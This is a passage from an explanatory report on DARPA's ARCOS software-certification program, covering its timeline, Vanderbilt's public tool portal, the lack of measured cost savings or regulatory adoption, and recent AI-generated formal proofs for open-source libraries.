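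In June 2024, the DARPA official Benjamin Bishop described ARCOS as work in progress. According to C4ISRNET, he said that tools could examine a file's metadata, which would contain proof that the software is secure, and verify its safety automatically. Bishop also credited the Defense Department's laborious approval steps with improving past systems. The copter example suggests one reason they might help, because the engineers found the GPS problem by having to think carefully about what the requirements meant. A tool that let developers skip that work could speed up certification but lead to worse software.

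If the contracts started between March and September 2020, DARPA's planned 48 months would have ended between March and September 2024. The public evidence fits this. The CLARISSA team cited a final report from 2024 and by August of that year was describing the program's purpose in the past tense. These sources do not give an official end date, so it is unclear whether every team finished on schedule.

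### The public tools

After the research, Vanderbilt University put many of the tools online through a portal. *ARCOS Tool Portal Now Open*, from Vanderbilt's Institute for Software Integrated Systems, describes a collection of simulators, verification tools and tool suites meant to keep the program's tools, data and lessons accessible. According to Dey's *New Tool Portal*, DARPA supported the portal.

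Vanderbilt's Institute for Software Integrated Systems probably announced the portal in the second half of October 2025, more than a year after the planned end of the program. The launch notice has no date, but it appears above an item about an October 16–17 meeting on the institute's news page, and a copy of the page saved on October 31 already includes it.

The available tools include RACK. Users can create an account, launch it and follow a tutorial, according to *Now Available on the ARCOS Tool Portal*, from Vanderbilt's Institute for Software Integrated Systems. This makes it easier for outsiders to test the teams' claims, but the notices do not show how many people use the tools or whether any certifier does.

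### Results and adoption

The teams' publications do not report a measured reduction in the time or cost of certification, so there is no published figure for a system that used ARCOS tools to compare with GE's estimate for recertifying modest changes. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* mentions positive feedback from people who wrote and evaluated assurance cases in avionics and nuclear projects, but it gives no figures, and such feedback is weak evidence of savings. Near the planned end of the program, Bloomfield still presented "higher assurance at lower cost in less time" with a question mark.

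The publications also do not identify a certifying authority that has approved a system using ARCOS tools. The closest example is a civilian project with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, described by Bloomfield, that built on CLARISSA's approach to make the commission's reviews of digital safety systems more efficient. Its test problem was Hardens, a demonstration of a system for shutting down a nuclear reactor. Bloomfield found that ten reusable argument templates could explain the core of the case. But some of the evidence consisted only of instructions for producing it, and the study explicitly did not assess whether the system would be acceptable in a real reactor. The project shows that a regulator was interested in the approach, but not that the regulator adopted it.

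### Automated evidence in 2025 and 2026

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) concludes that CLARISSA's method for estimating confidence is a reasonable choice for safety arguments about advanced AI systems when a rough estimate is enough.

Progress in generating evidence has been much faster. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its AI model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic worked on the project with Theorem. For comparison, verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, had taken 20 person-years.

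This greatly strengthens the case for automating TA1, including for software whose developers did not design it for proof. It helps less with the problems TA3 was meant to solve. One of the new results shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A certifier could use such a proof, but the proof would not have revealed that the copter needed a third response to a low battery.
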